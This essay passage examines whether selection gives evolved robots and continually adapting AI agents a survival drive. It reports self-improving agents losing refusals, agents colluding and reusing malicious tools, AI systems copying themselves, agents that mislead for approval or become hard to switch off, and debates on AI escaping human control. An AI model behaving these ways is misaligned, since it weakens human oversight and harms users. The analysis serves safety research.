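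People might also hesitate to use the controls. Robots with big eyes or appealing sounds could gain an advantage if their owners gave them extra energy or refused to switch them off. Eiben and colleagues add that some people may see evolving robots as a form of life that deserves protection, and so regard using the kill switch as killing.

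## Whether survival behaviour becomes an internal drive

Selection can produce a robot that heads for food when its energy runs low without giving it a desire to stay alive. The mEDEA robots that did this had networks with fixed weights, which turned an energy reading and a food direction into wheel speeds. Similarly, a thermostat switches on the heating when the room gets cold, without any preference for warmth. If the food had begun to drain energy, the network would have kept steering the robot towards it for the rest of the controller's life.

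### What would count as a drive

A survival drive works across situations, so a test has to put the agent in a different situation from the one in which its behaviour evolved. Suppose a robot has evolved to drive to a blue light, where there is a charger, whenever its battery falls below 30%. An experimenter could expose it to a threat its ancestors never met, for instance sand that clogs its wheels while its battery stays full. The sand would not trigger a habit that depends on low battery, but a robot that valued its own survival would start avoiding the sand once it had a chance to learn what sand does. Failure to avoid it before then would prove little.

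The experimenter could also put the charger behind a door that opens when the robot pushes a button. A robot with a fixed network can't learn to push the button. A robot that does learn may still be seeking the charger's light rather than the charge. The experimenter could find out which it seeks by moving the power to an unlit charger, a test similar to disabling the patch for Floreano and Keller's charging robots.

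Showing that the robot values survival for its own sake is harder, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Suppose the robot earns a point for every puck. It can collect 20 pucks in a room that will then destroy it, or leave and collect 12 over the rest of its life. A robot that values survival only as a way to get pucks will take the 20. A robot that also values its own survival at more than 8 pucks will leave. If 30 pucks were available outside, both robots would leave, and the test could not distinguish them. The test therefore needs a choice in which surviving reduces the robot's total reward, rather than just delaying it.

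### Learning within a life, selection across lives

Agents that learn from rewards are the best candidates for having a drive. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Usually a designer decides what earns a reward. In a few experiments, the agent's inherited genome determines this instead, so selection can change what earns a reward over generations while each agent learns from its rewards within its lifetime.

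During its life, an agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward under the reward function it was born with. Its offspring inherit that function with small random changes. If some agents happen to get reward from eating, they learn to find food, live longer and have more offspring, so a reward for eating spreads. The survey *Learning and evolution* points out that selection receives only one number per life, the number of offspring. The senses supply information all the time, but it indicates very little about how well the agent is doing. Evolution may be able to turn that information into rewards that the agent generates for itself.

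Ackley and Littman built a system of this kind in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants, predators, trees and walls. A creature died if it ran out of energy or suffered too much damage, and reproduced if it had stored enough energy. There was no score for any task. Each creature inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, rated how good the current situation was. An action network chose the next move, and learning changed its weights after birth. The reward was the change in the rating:

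reward = rating now − rating one step earlier

If the evaluation network scores an open field 0.2 and a nearby plant 0.6, moving from the field to the plant produces a reward of 0.4, and the creature becomes more likely to make that move again. A creature whose evaluation network scored predators highly would learn to approach them just as readily, but would probably not live long enough to reproduce. Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations that could only learn or only evolve.

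Inherited rewards matter most for dangers that kill. As Kanagawa and Doya (2025) note in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, an individual can't learn from its own death. It can learn only from what comes before, such as the sight of a predator, and only if its reward function makes that sight unpleasant. Selection can therefore produce rewards for things that were associated with survival in its ancestors' environment, but that doesn't establish that the individual values survival itself.

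### Evolved rewards on a few real robots

Evolution needs more individuals than laboratories have robots. The Cyber Rodent project had four robots, each a rat-like machine 22 centimetres long that could latch on to battery packs and exchange genomes by infrared. In *Darwinian Embodied Evolution of the Learning Ability for Survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and colleagues (2011) therefore put a population of virtual agents inside each robot and had them take turns controlling it.

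Each agent learned foraging and mating from scratch. Its genome specified some settings for the learning process, extra rewards to guide it, and a small network that chose between foraging and mating. The agents never exchanged or compared scores. To have offspring, an agent had to swap genomes with an agent in another robot, and its chances were better if it had more energy at that moment. An agent that learned quickly to find batteries and partners therefore left more offspring.

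Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward Evolutionary and Developmental Intelligence*, report that 40 generations in simulation produced distinct reward functions for seeing a battery and seeing another robot. Elfwing's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, reports that embodied evolution worked about as well as conventional evolution with central selection across 20 simulation runs. Two real robots given the best evolved settings learned both behaviours about as well as the simulated ones.

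However, these evolved rewards could not give the agents new goals. They were of a type called potential-based shaping rewards:

extra reward = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and evolution sets the potential of each state. Suppose a spot near a battery has a potential of 1 and a distant one has 0. If we ignore γ, an agent earns 1 for driving up to the battery and loses 1 for driving away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Over a lifetime, the extra rewards cancel out except for an amount that depends on where the agent started. They give a learner early feedback that it is getting closer, but they don't change which behaviour earns the most in the long run.

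The designers had chosen the goals. In a later experiment with the same framework, agents received a fixed reward of 1 for each battery captured and each successful mating, and no other rewards. Evolution affected how quickly the agents learned to pursue these goals. In the 2011 experiment, it improved learning so much that the setting for random exploration soon fell to zero, and agents always took the action they currently rated best.

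### When foraging and mating compete

That later experiment tested what happens when getting energy conflicts with mating. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated four robots with 20 virtual agents each, in an arena 2.5 metres square. An agent controlled its robot for three turns of 400 steps, and died early if its energy ran out. They tested seven battery counts, from 4 to 16, with ten runs of 1,000 generations for each.

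The conflict arose when an agent could see both a battery and the tail-lamp of another robot. Mating required the two robots to face each other, so the agent had to wait for the other robot to turn round. Some agents, called foragers, always went for the battery, while others, called trackers, followed the tail-lamp and waited as long as their own energy was above a certain threshold. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 of a mixture. Although mixed populations were rare, the most successful population was mixed at four of the seven battery densities.

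The reported averages fit a simple formula:

offspring = number of matings × (own energy + partner's energy)

In a population of foragers, each agent mated about 10 times with an average energy of 0.81 of the maximum, which gives 10 × 2 × 0.81, or about 16 offspring. In a population of trackers, each mated about 13 times with an average energy of 0.77, which gives 13 × 2 × 0.77, or about 20. Trackers traded some energy for more matings and left more offspring as a result.

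A few foragers among many trackers did better still, because the trackers waited for mates, so the foragers didn't have to. The foragers mated almost as often as the trackers and had more energy when they did. This advantage shrank as foragers became more common, and the two types did equally well when foragers made up about 25% of the population.

Selection therefore does not always favour agents that put their own energy first. Elfwing reports similar evidence from an earlier version of the system, in which central selection for captured batteries produced agents that captured more batteries, while selection through mating produced agents that mated more.

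The 2014 agents learned, but a network with five inherited weights controlled how they weighed energy against mating, and those weights stayed the same throughout an agent's life. A tracker's threshold is an evolved priority, much like the 30% rule of the imaginary robot at the charger. If batteries had become dangerous to approach, a tracker could have learned a different way of driving towards them, but not a different rule for when to go.

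### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya let the goals evolve as well. In the simulation that Kanagawa and Doya (2024) describe in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, each agent had an energy level that rose when it ate and fell as it moved or simply stayed alive. Agents were more likely to die when they were old or low on energy, and more likely to have a child when they had plenty. A child appeared near its single parent and received 40% of the parent's energy. It also inherited the parent's reward function, with small random changes:

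reward = food weight × items eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × force of movement

Both weights started close to zero, so at first the agents had almost no preferences. Nobody rewarded them for surviving or reproducing. Each newborn began with a random network and had to learn its behaviour, because it inherited none from its parent. So a population could become good at finding food only if its agents were born with rewards that taught them to find it.

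The experiment started with 50 agents, and the population usually stayed between 130 and 150. Kanagawa and Doya had to set the agents' energy use carefully. When they increased the energy used for movement by half, the population died out in five of ten test runs, and when they doubled it, the population died out in all ten. With the chosen settings, they ran each environment five times for about ten million steps, which was 300 to 400 generations in the standard environment.

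| Environment | Average lifetime (steps) | Items eaten per 1,000 steps | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger arena | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than in the standard arena |
| Smaller arena | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
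| Food always near the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Food cluster that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Positive | Mostly negative |

A reward for eating evolved wherever food was hard to find. Where food was easy to find, agents lived more than ten times as long and the reward barely changed, because even agents with poor rewards got enough to eat. The agents that lived longest therefore had the weakest evolved preference for food. This fits Steyven and colleagues' advice to avoid environments with a large energy surplus when studying a new survival skill.

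Movement used energy, so a slightly negative weight on it makes sense as a kind of fatigue. The strongly positive weights in two runs are more surprising, since they encourage agents to waste energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns that have not yet found any food and so have nothing else to learn from. The agents' short lifetimes support this explanation. They updated their behaviour every 1,024 steps, so an agent that lived for the average 6,310 steps had only about six updates. A reward that gets newborns moving at once may therefore help them more than the energy it wastes later harms them.

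These agents come closer to having a drive than the mEDEA robots do, because they inherit a preference and can learn new ways to satisfy it. If food moved behind an obstacle, an agent could learn to go around it. But the formula rewards eating rather than energy. If food stopped supplying energy, the agent would still earn the same reward for eating it and would keep eating until it starved. The agent would also have no reason to learn to use a charging spot, because gaining energy without eating would earn no reward. Eating earns the same reward whether the agent's energy is high or low, although the agent can sense its energy level.

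The agents also don't look far ahead. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 5,000 steps away for less than 1%. If an agent could eat a large meal now but would die afterwards, it would weigh the meal mainly against what it could eat in the next few thousand steps. The agents evolved a drive for food, which usually keeps them alive.

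One could object that animals are built in much the same way. Hunger, thirst, pain and fear each respond to something narrower than death, and together they cover most of the situations an animal meets. A large enough set of similarly narrow rewards could make an agent protect itself in many circumstances, and it would be reasonable to call this a survival drive. The set would still have gaps where the agent's ancestors met no danger or where a signal no longer accompanied danger, so new threats are a better test than familiar ones.

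### Rewards for things that harm

Evolved rewards also went wrong in environments familiar to the agents' ancestors. In another version of the 2024 experiment, a quarter of the food items the arena could hold were poisonous. Eating one used up about half a unit of energy (the paper gives both 0.4 and 0.6), while normal food supplied one unit. The agents could tell the two apart and had a separate reward weight for each. Yet in most runs the weight for poison evolved to be positive, but lower than the weight for normal food. With harmless but poor food, which supplied 0.2 units, the weight ranged from mostly negative to positive.

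Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection fixes the most important reward and lets the less important ones vary. Poison might matter so little because, by a rough calculation, an agent that eats everything still gains about 0.6 units per item if it comes across three normal items for each poisonous one. An agent that avoided poison would do better, but a newborn with only a few updates may benefit more from simply learning to approach anything that looks like food.

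The 2025 study added predators. Both predators and prey learned from scratch in each life, and both inherited weights for eating, for movement, and for the sight of prey and predators. The sight of a predator gave the prey

reward = 0.1 × predator weight × nearness

where nearness runs from 0, out of range, to 1, touching. With a weight of −20, a predator at a nearness of 0.5 costs the prey one unit of reward at every step, so the prey learns to turn away. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative weight of this kind fear.

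Fear of predators often evolved, but not always. In two of the five standard runs, most prey ended up with a positive weight for predators instead. These prey also found the sight of one another strongly rewarding, which kept them in groups, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping replaced fear as a defence. In a third run, the prey split into two lines of descent after about five million steps. One lived in larger groups and mostly had a positive weight for predators, while the other was fearful, more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. Both lines survived for a long time, but the fearful line outnumbered the other from between eight and nine million steps onward.

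In a separate experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. Falling into one took away 10 units of energy, as much as ten food items supply, and could easily kill an agent that was low on energy. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved a positive weight for the sight of pitfalls. In the run for which Kanagawa and Doya mapped deaths, many agents died near a pitfall. Two other runs ended in extinction.

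The likely reason is that food collected around the pitfalls. An agent attracted to them risked its life but could eat enough to reproduce, and some agents survived three or four falls. Selection favours agents that leave more offspring, even if they die sooner, so the reward did not track danger. Kanagawa and Doya argue that fear needs a threat that hunts, kills and grows in number. They may be right, but the pitfalls differed from the predators in all three ways and in where the food lay, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Experiments with pitfalls that killed immediately, or with food scattered evenly among them, would help identify it.

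Predators with wide mouths, which caught prey easily, even tended to evolve a negative reward weight for eating. Such a predator would learn to avoid its only source of energy, and could live only on prey it caught for some other reason, such as bumping into them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept the predators from exhausting their prey. In one run where wide-mouthed predators had high weights for eating, the number of prey collapsed and the predators died out.

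These results bear on a proposal by Doya and Taniguchi that agents should first acquire the ability to survive and reproduce. Designers would then add a reward for the assigned task, as people do when they train animals. Doya and Taniguchi hope that designers would then not have to program common sense, such as not destroying oneself. But agents that evolved in this way came to find poison and pitfalls rewarding. A designer who relied on evolution for self-preservation would have to check which rewards had evolved.

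### When behaviour becomes inborn

A reward function matters only while the agent still has something to learn. Learning takes time, and a newborn performs badly in the meantime. Elfwing explains that evolution therefore tends to favour individuals that can do from birth what others have to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learned behaviour can guide evolution. Watson and Wiles demonstrated the effect in *The Rise and Fall of Learning*, using a population of neural networks whose learning rate could evolve.

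The same thing happened to Ackley and Littman's creatures. The researchers followed one successful population far beyond the usual time limit and measured how much different genes changed, because selection removes harmful changes to important genes and so makes them change slowly. For roughly the first 600,000 steps, the genes that changed least were those that made the evaluation network rate plants highly. Later, the genes that made newborns approach plants without learning changed least, and selection no longer kept the evaluation genes from drifting.

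Ackley and Littman called this shielding. Once a creature does the right thing from birth, a bad evaluation network does little harm, so selection no longer corrects it. The population can go on eating and avoiding danger while its inherited preferences decay, so an observer couldn't tell from this behaviour that the reward that first produced it had gone. If the surroundings then changed and the creatures had to learn again, they would learn from the decayed preferences.

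Inborn behaviour does not always replace learning. Morgan and colleagues (2020, *Cognition*) cite theoretical work in which learning slows the final step of that replacement. If every individual reliably learns a behaviour, being born with it brings little advantage, so selection does little to spread the genes for it. The outcome depends on how much an individual loses while it is still learning. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations the replacement could not happen, because every newborn started with a random network. This design kept the evolved rewards exposed to selection, which makes them easier to study but may make them last longer than they would in a system that passes on behaviour.

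Reward can also become less important while learning continues. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution gradually lets agents learn from information other than reward. For example, a mutation might make a particular sight or sound change what the agent learns, without any reward. If this helps, selection keeps the mutation, and over many generations the species relies less and less on explicit rewards. Such an agent could learn excellent survival behaviour, yet an experimenter might find very little reward behind it.

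A drive that a designer has built in can weaken too. Montes-Gonzalez evolved e-puck robots to find a feeding zone, using a controller that combined a neural network with a hunger signal that encouraged exploration. The hand-set strength of this signal was 0.6. Conventional evolution reduced it to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19 in three runs, so in the last case hunger slightly discouraged exploration. The built-in reflex to avoid obstacles also became weaker in every run. Three runs are few, and the network may have evolved to perform the hunger signal's function. Even so, the part of the controller that most resembled a drive to find food became less important in robots that were selected for finding it.

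## When AI agents that adapt after deployment are selected for persistence

Programs on a server can evolve, as robots do in embodied evolution, if they differ from one another, resemble the versions they came from and spread at different rates. A continually adapting agent, meaning an AI agent whose weights, memory, instructions or tools keep changing after deployment, might therefore come under similar pressures. Many such agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to write, follow instructions and use software.

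### Three conditions that are easy to meet

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks stresses that the resemblance doesn't have to come from reproduction. A developer can modify an old agent, reuse its training data for a new one, or let the new one imitate it. Even web browsers meet these conditions, since Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out and rivals copied Chrome's features. We can therefore infer little about which traits will spread from the fact that a system meets the conditions.

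Nor does it show that a particular change in behaviour came from selection. The full version of Price's equation separates selection from other causes:

change in mean trait = Cov(copies, trait) / mean copies + average of (copies × change from original to copy) / mean copies

The covariance measures selection. The other term, which was zero in the imaginary pen with the pucks, measures any change in the trait between one version and the next, including change from learning.

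Suppose a company runs ten agents that each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a month of learning lowers every agent's rate to 80%. All ten agents continue, so the covariance is zero and the whole drop comes from learning. Now suppose five agents refuse 100% of harmful requests and five refuse 80%. The company replaces the five slowest agents with copies of the five fastest, which happen to be the ones that refuse 80%. The average again drops from 90% to 80%, this time through selection. A safety test at the end of the month would give the same result in both cases, so the company could tell them apart only from a record of which agents it copied and deleted.

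Researchers often call gradual change through learning "drift", though it has nothing to do with the genetic drift of small populations. Selection for persistence requires more than drift, because a trait has to spread by keeping an agent, or some part of one, in use. Whether this can happen depends on what the agent's later versions inherit and on what gets rid of it:

| Kind of adaptation | What carries over | What removes it | Does the task score decide? |
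|---|---|---|---|
| One agent updates its weights | The old weights, slightly changed | The next update | Mostly, if training reinforces whatever scored well |
| One agent rewrites its memory or skills | Notes, past attempts and tools | Deletion, or never coming up again | Partly, since relevance to the new task also counts |
| Many agents copy prompts, tools or strategies | Text, code or a visible example | Agents switching to something else | Partly, since a tool may spread because it looks useful |
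| Developers and users choose which models continue | Weights, designs, data and training methods | Retirement or loss of users | Partly, since price, safety, regulation and the trouble of switching also count |

### Agents that change their own weights and memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether models and agents stay safe while they improve themselves. Some of the models had trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights on the results. All of these models became less safe, and in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps, the share of safe responses declined gradually. Another agent had learned to operate a computer by practising the kinds of task it had failed. It no longer refused harmful instructions, and it lost its earlier caution about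 phishing websites.

Each of these models had a single line of weights, and each update replaced the previous one. No variant outlasted another, so the covariance term in Price's equation is zero and the decline in safety is drift. A likely reason for the decline is that the training rewarded solved problems and did nothing to maintain refusals. The evaluation genes of Ackley and Littman's creatures decayed in a similar way once selection no longer corrected them. But the training may also have taught the models to comply, and comparing them before and after training can't rule this out.

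Memory can change behaviour just as much without any change in the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write down the strategies it learned over three rounds of software repairs, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without these notes and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models of the time on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote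 the histories by hand, the result shows how closely agents follow their memories but not which memories would have lasted.

When an agent's memory has limited room, selection can act on the notes stored in it. Suppose an agent has to delete a note whenever its memory is full. Note A comes up in 2 tasks out of 100 and prevents a failure both times. Note B is vague advice that comes up in 50 tasks and makes no difference. The agent will delete A if it removes the note it has used least, and B if it removes the note that has prevented the fewest failures. Under the rule based on use, notes that seem relevant to everything will accumulate whether or not they improve the work. This would be selection for persistence, but of individual notes, and the agent as a whole may gain nothing from it.

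### A habit that costs the agent money

An agent's behaviour can drift in ways that look self-interested but aren't. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that abandon trained behaviour after deployment in favour of what it calls self-interested strategies. In one experiment, an agent solving mathematics problems lost 0.7 units if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it reasoned without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool was therefore worth the extra 0.5 units if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than about 42 points on an easy one.

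The agents worked on easy problems, with a record of their earlier choices and rewards in the prompt, and then faced hard ones. Han and colleagues compared an untreated model with two versions that had learned to use the tool, one from pairs of better and worse answers (a method called DPO) and one from rewards (GRPO). They also tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model:

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at the start and in round five | Correct answers on hard problems, at the start and in round five |
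|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untreated | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 hard problems. If the test was that size, the untreated model solved only seven fewer problems by the end, which could be chance. The drop in tool use is much too large to be chance in all three Qwen versions.

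Under the experiment's own scoring, the change left the GRPO version worse off on hard problems. It saved about 0.2 units per problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 units because it gave fewer correct answers. Using the tool less had helped on easy problems, and the agent carried that habit over to hard ones, where it didn't help. The saving also had no effect on whether the agent kept running or left any copies, so the experiment gives no evidence of selection for persistence.

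### Strategies that spread between agents

Han and colleagues also studied a group of eight agents that each decided, in every round, whether to collude. In one version of the game, if at least four agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, each colluder lost 20%. The other agents' capital stayed the same. After each round, all the agents received a record of everyone's choices and payoffs.

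Training agents against collusion reduced it at first. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, agents without this training chose to collude in 76.8% of decisions, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. These percentages are consistent with 56 decisions, one from each of eight agents in seven games. Over the three rounds, collusion became more common when two or four agents were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

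The success of collusion depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose each of the eight agents colludes with a probability of 35.7%, independently of the others. With a threshold of four, an agent that colludes needs at least three of the other seven to join in, which happens 48% of the time, so collusion roughly breaks even. With a threshold of six, it succeeds only 6% of the time. The starting rate matters too. If the probability is 57.1% and the threshold is four, an agent that colludes succeeds 87% of the time. Small differences in the starting rate can therefore decide whether a strategy spreads or disappears.

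In this game, strategies spread through a shared written record. The same eight agents played throughout, even if they lost capital. The game also lacked a pressure that was central to the robots' evolution under mEDEA, where a genome gained by reaching more robots than its competitors did. Here every agent saw every other agent's choices, so no strategy could gain by reaching more agents. A strategy's spread depended on its payoff and on how many agents already used it.

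Some tools can spread more than others. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases. When the agents searched the internet for tools, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A tool with a hidden backdoor can do its job well, so selecting tools by task score wouldn't stop it from spreading. The malicious tools did not evolve, because the researchers chose them for the test. But the result shows that agents can copy code because it looks useful, so selection could act on how useful a tool looks.

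### Copying the best learners

Well before these studies, researchers had found that copying between learners could change what the learners did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined population-based training, which trains many networks side by side. At regular intervals, a program ranks the networks by task score alone, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the weights and settings of the best 20%, and randomly alters the copies' training settings.

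Krueger and colleagues studied incentives that a learner normally ignores. In their simplest test, an agent played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point but raised the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperated averaged 0 per round, while one that always defected averaged −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect.

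With ordinary training, agents nearly always defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with a large population, agents often cooperated instead. The reward was the same, but the program now compared agents with one another. Those that already cooperated regularly tended to score higher, so their weights replaced those of the defectors. In a similar test, predictors could make their future targets easier to predict by giving worse answers now, and population-based training again led them to do so.

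Moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round remedied this, bringing cooperation back close to the level of ordinary training. An agent that cooperated still lost half a point, but the next agent to arrive received the benefit. A lone cooperator among defectors would score −1, its successor 0.5 and the rest −0.5, so the cooperator would rank last. Cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten agents and copying after every round.

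Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Moving the learners around didn't solve the problem in this simulation.

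The game shows that a rule for keeping the best agents can reward behaviour over a longer period than each agent's own training does. It does not show a survival drive, because the agent's whole policy was one number, its probability of defecting, and so it could not represent its own future. Cooperation didn't require selection between agents either, since another learning algorithm cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any copying. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a misleading correlation between cooperating and being rewarded, since an agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated and is receiving the benefit of that earlier choice.

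### Breeders and markets

Hendrycks expects competition to select for much worse behaviour. Companies and armed forces that delegate more decisions to AI agents gain an advantage over those that don't, so human supervision shrinks. Agents whose users tell them only not to get caught breaking the law have more options than agents told never to break it, so they generally do better and rivals copy them. Agents that become part of power grids or financial systems are harder to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

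In this argument, "selfish" covers any behaviour that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI system that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed can count as selfish. Much of what Hendrycks predicts could therefore come true without any agent having a survival drive. He also expects many agents to protect themselves, however, because they can't achieve their goals once they stop working.

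The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows from this. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, which they define by who controls reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and have unequal numbers of offspring, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. Similarly, GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. People can also reject systems that show signs of selfishness. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

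They don't claim that domesticated animals or AI systems are necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. They don't deny that markets can have unintended results, but they point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded it.

The comparison with airlines works only if the people choosing can see the danger, as they can when a plane crashes. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests might have seemed satisfactory to a customer who used it only to repair software. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that modern AI systems are opaque, but reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history. They add that breeding without this knowledge sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

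People can also select for persistence without wanting it. Suppose a company uses two agents. One does work worth 100 a month and would cost 10 to replace. The other does work worth 90, but so many of the company's systems depend on it that replacing it would cost 500. When a new agent worth 110 a month appears, replacing the better agent pays for itself in one month. Replacing the worse one takes 25 months to pay for itself, so the less useful agent may well last longer, even though the company controls every decision about copying and removal.

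This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, which Boudry and Friederich place between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The people who control copying can prevent it only if they notice what they are selecting for. The agent in the example need not have made itself indispensable on purpose, so even a market full of such agents would not be evidence of a survival drive.

### When nobody controls the copying

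Both sides agree that selection would be dangerous if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to moving from the first kind of scenario to the second.

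Müller and colleagues argue that control is already weak where anyone can download and modify a model. A company may select for obedience, but platforms that use its model may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, even if thousands of people do it with different aims, just as medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. This is a good argument against a general trend towards dominance, but a weaker one against traits that help a system stay in use whichever of those preferences its users have.

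The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about who controls copying. In Tierra, an older simulation, programs by contrast copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody scored them on a task, and parasites evolved. But human-chosen tests don't guarantee the behaviour people want, as Krueger and colleagues found with a score that the designers had also chosen.

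Müller and colleagues also object that breeders of cattle or maize never had to select for intelligence. Selecting AI systems for greater ability could narrow the ability gap that lets humans control them. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a board, whereas an agent that can run code and rent servers can affect whether it keeps running, whatever it is trying to do.

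Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can fail, because tests of outward behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Evolution would also require that the copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some last longer or spread more than others.

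Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, since whether it is copied in future doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This argument is strong for a model that stays fixed until its developers replace it, but weaker for an agent that learns from approval. If misleading answers earn good feedback, the agent may store them as successes and use them again, so their future use does depend on whether they work. Even then, the deception benefits a pattern of behaviour, and the agent need not care whether it continues to run.

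The two sides disagree but propose similar rules. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he expects that any that escaped would end up in a long contest with defenders, as computer viruses have. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control, much like the reproduction centres proposed for robots. The institute also points out that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Such faster change makes evolution more powerful but not necessarily more Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligent systems directing their own development would not be subject to blind selection.

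### Agents that would have to pay their way

An AI agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be the closest equivalent to a robot that has to find food. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) includes market performance and survival among the pressures that could act on AI agents, but it describes no agent that needs income to keep running.

Under such an arrangement, either the owner or the agent could control copying. If an owner switches off every agent that earns less than it costs, the owner is acting as a breeder and using income as the task score. But an agent that could rent servers with its income and start copies there could spread without anyone choosing it. Earning would then help the agent spread, as foraging did for the mEDEA robots, which needed energy to carry their genomes to others.

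Rana and Singh propose checking a whole system for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies carry over to later versions.
- It can vary them, for example by rewriting its instructions or retraining.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as rewards, popularity or evading control.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser, cloud services or a robot.

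Their example is Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run and can also update its model. They describe an agent that can vary and carry changes forward. Whether those changes are more than learning within one lifetime depends on whether the agent also creates competing copies.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and models. They would also forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Combined with records of what was in use and for how long, the ancestry records would let researchers use Price's equation to separate selection from drift.

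### The same behaviour with different motives

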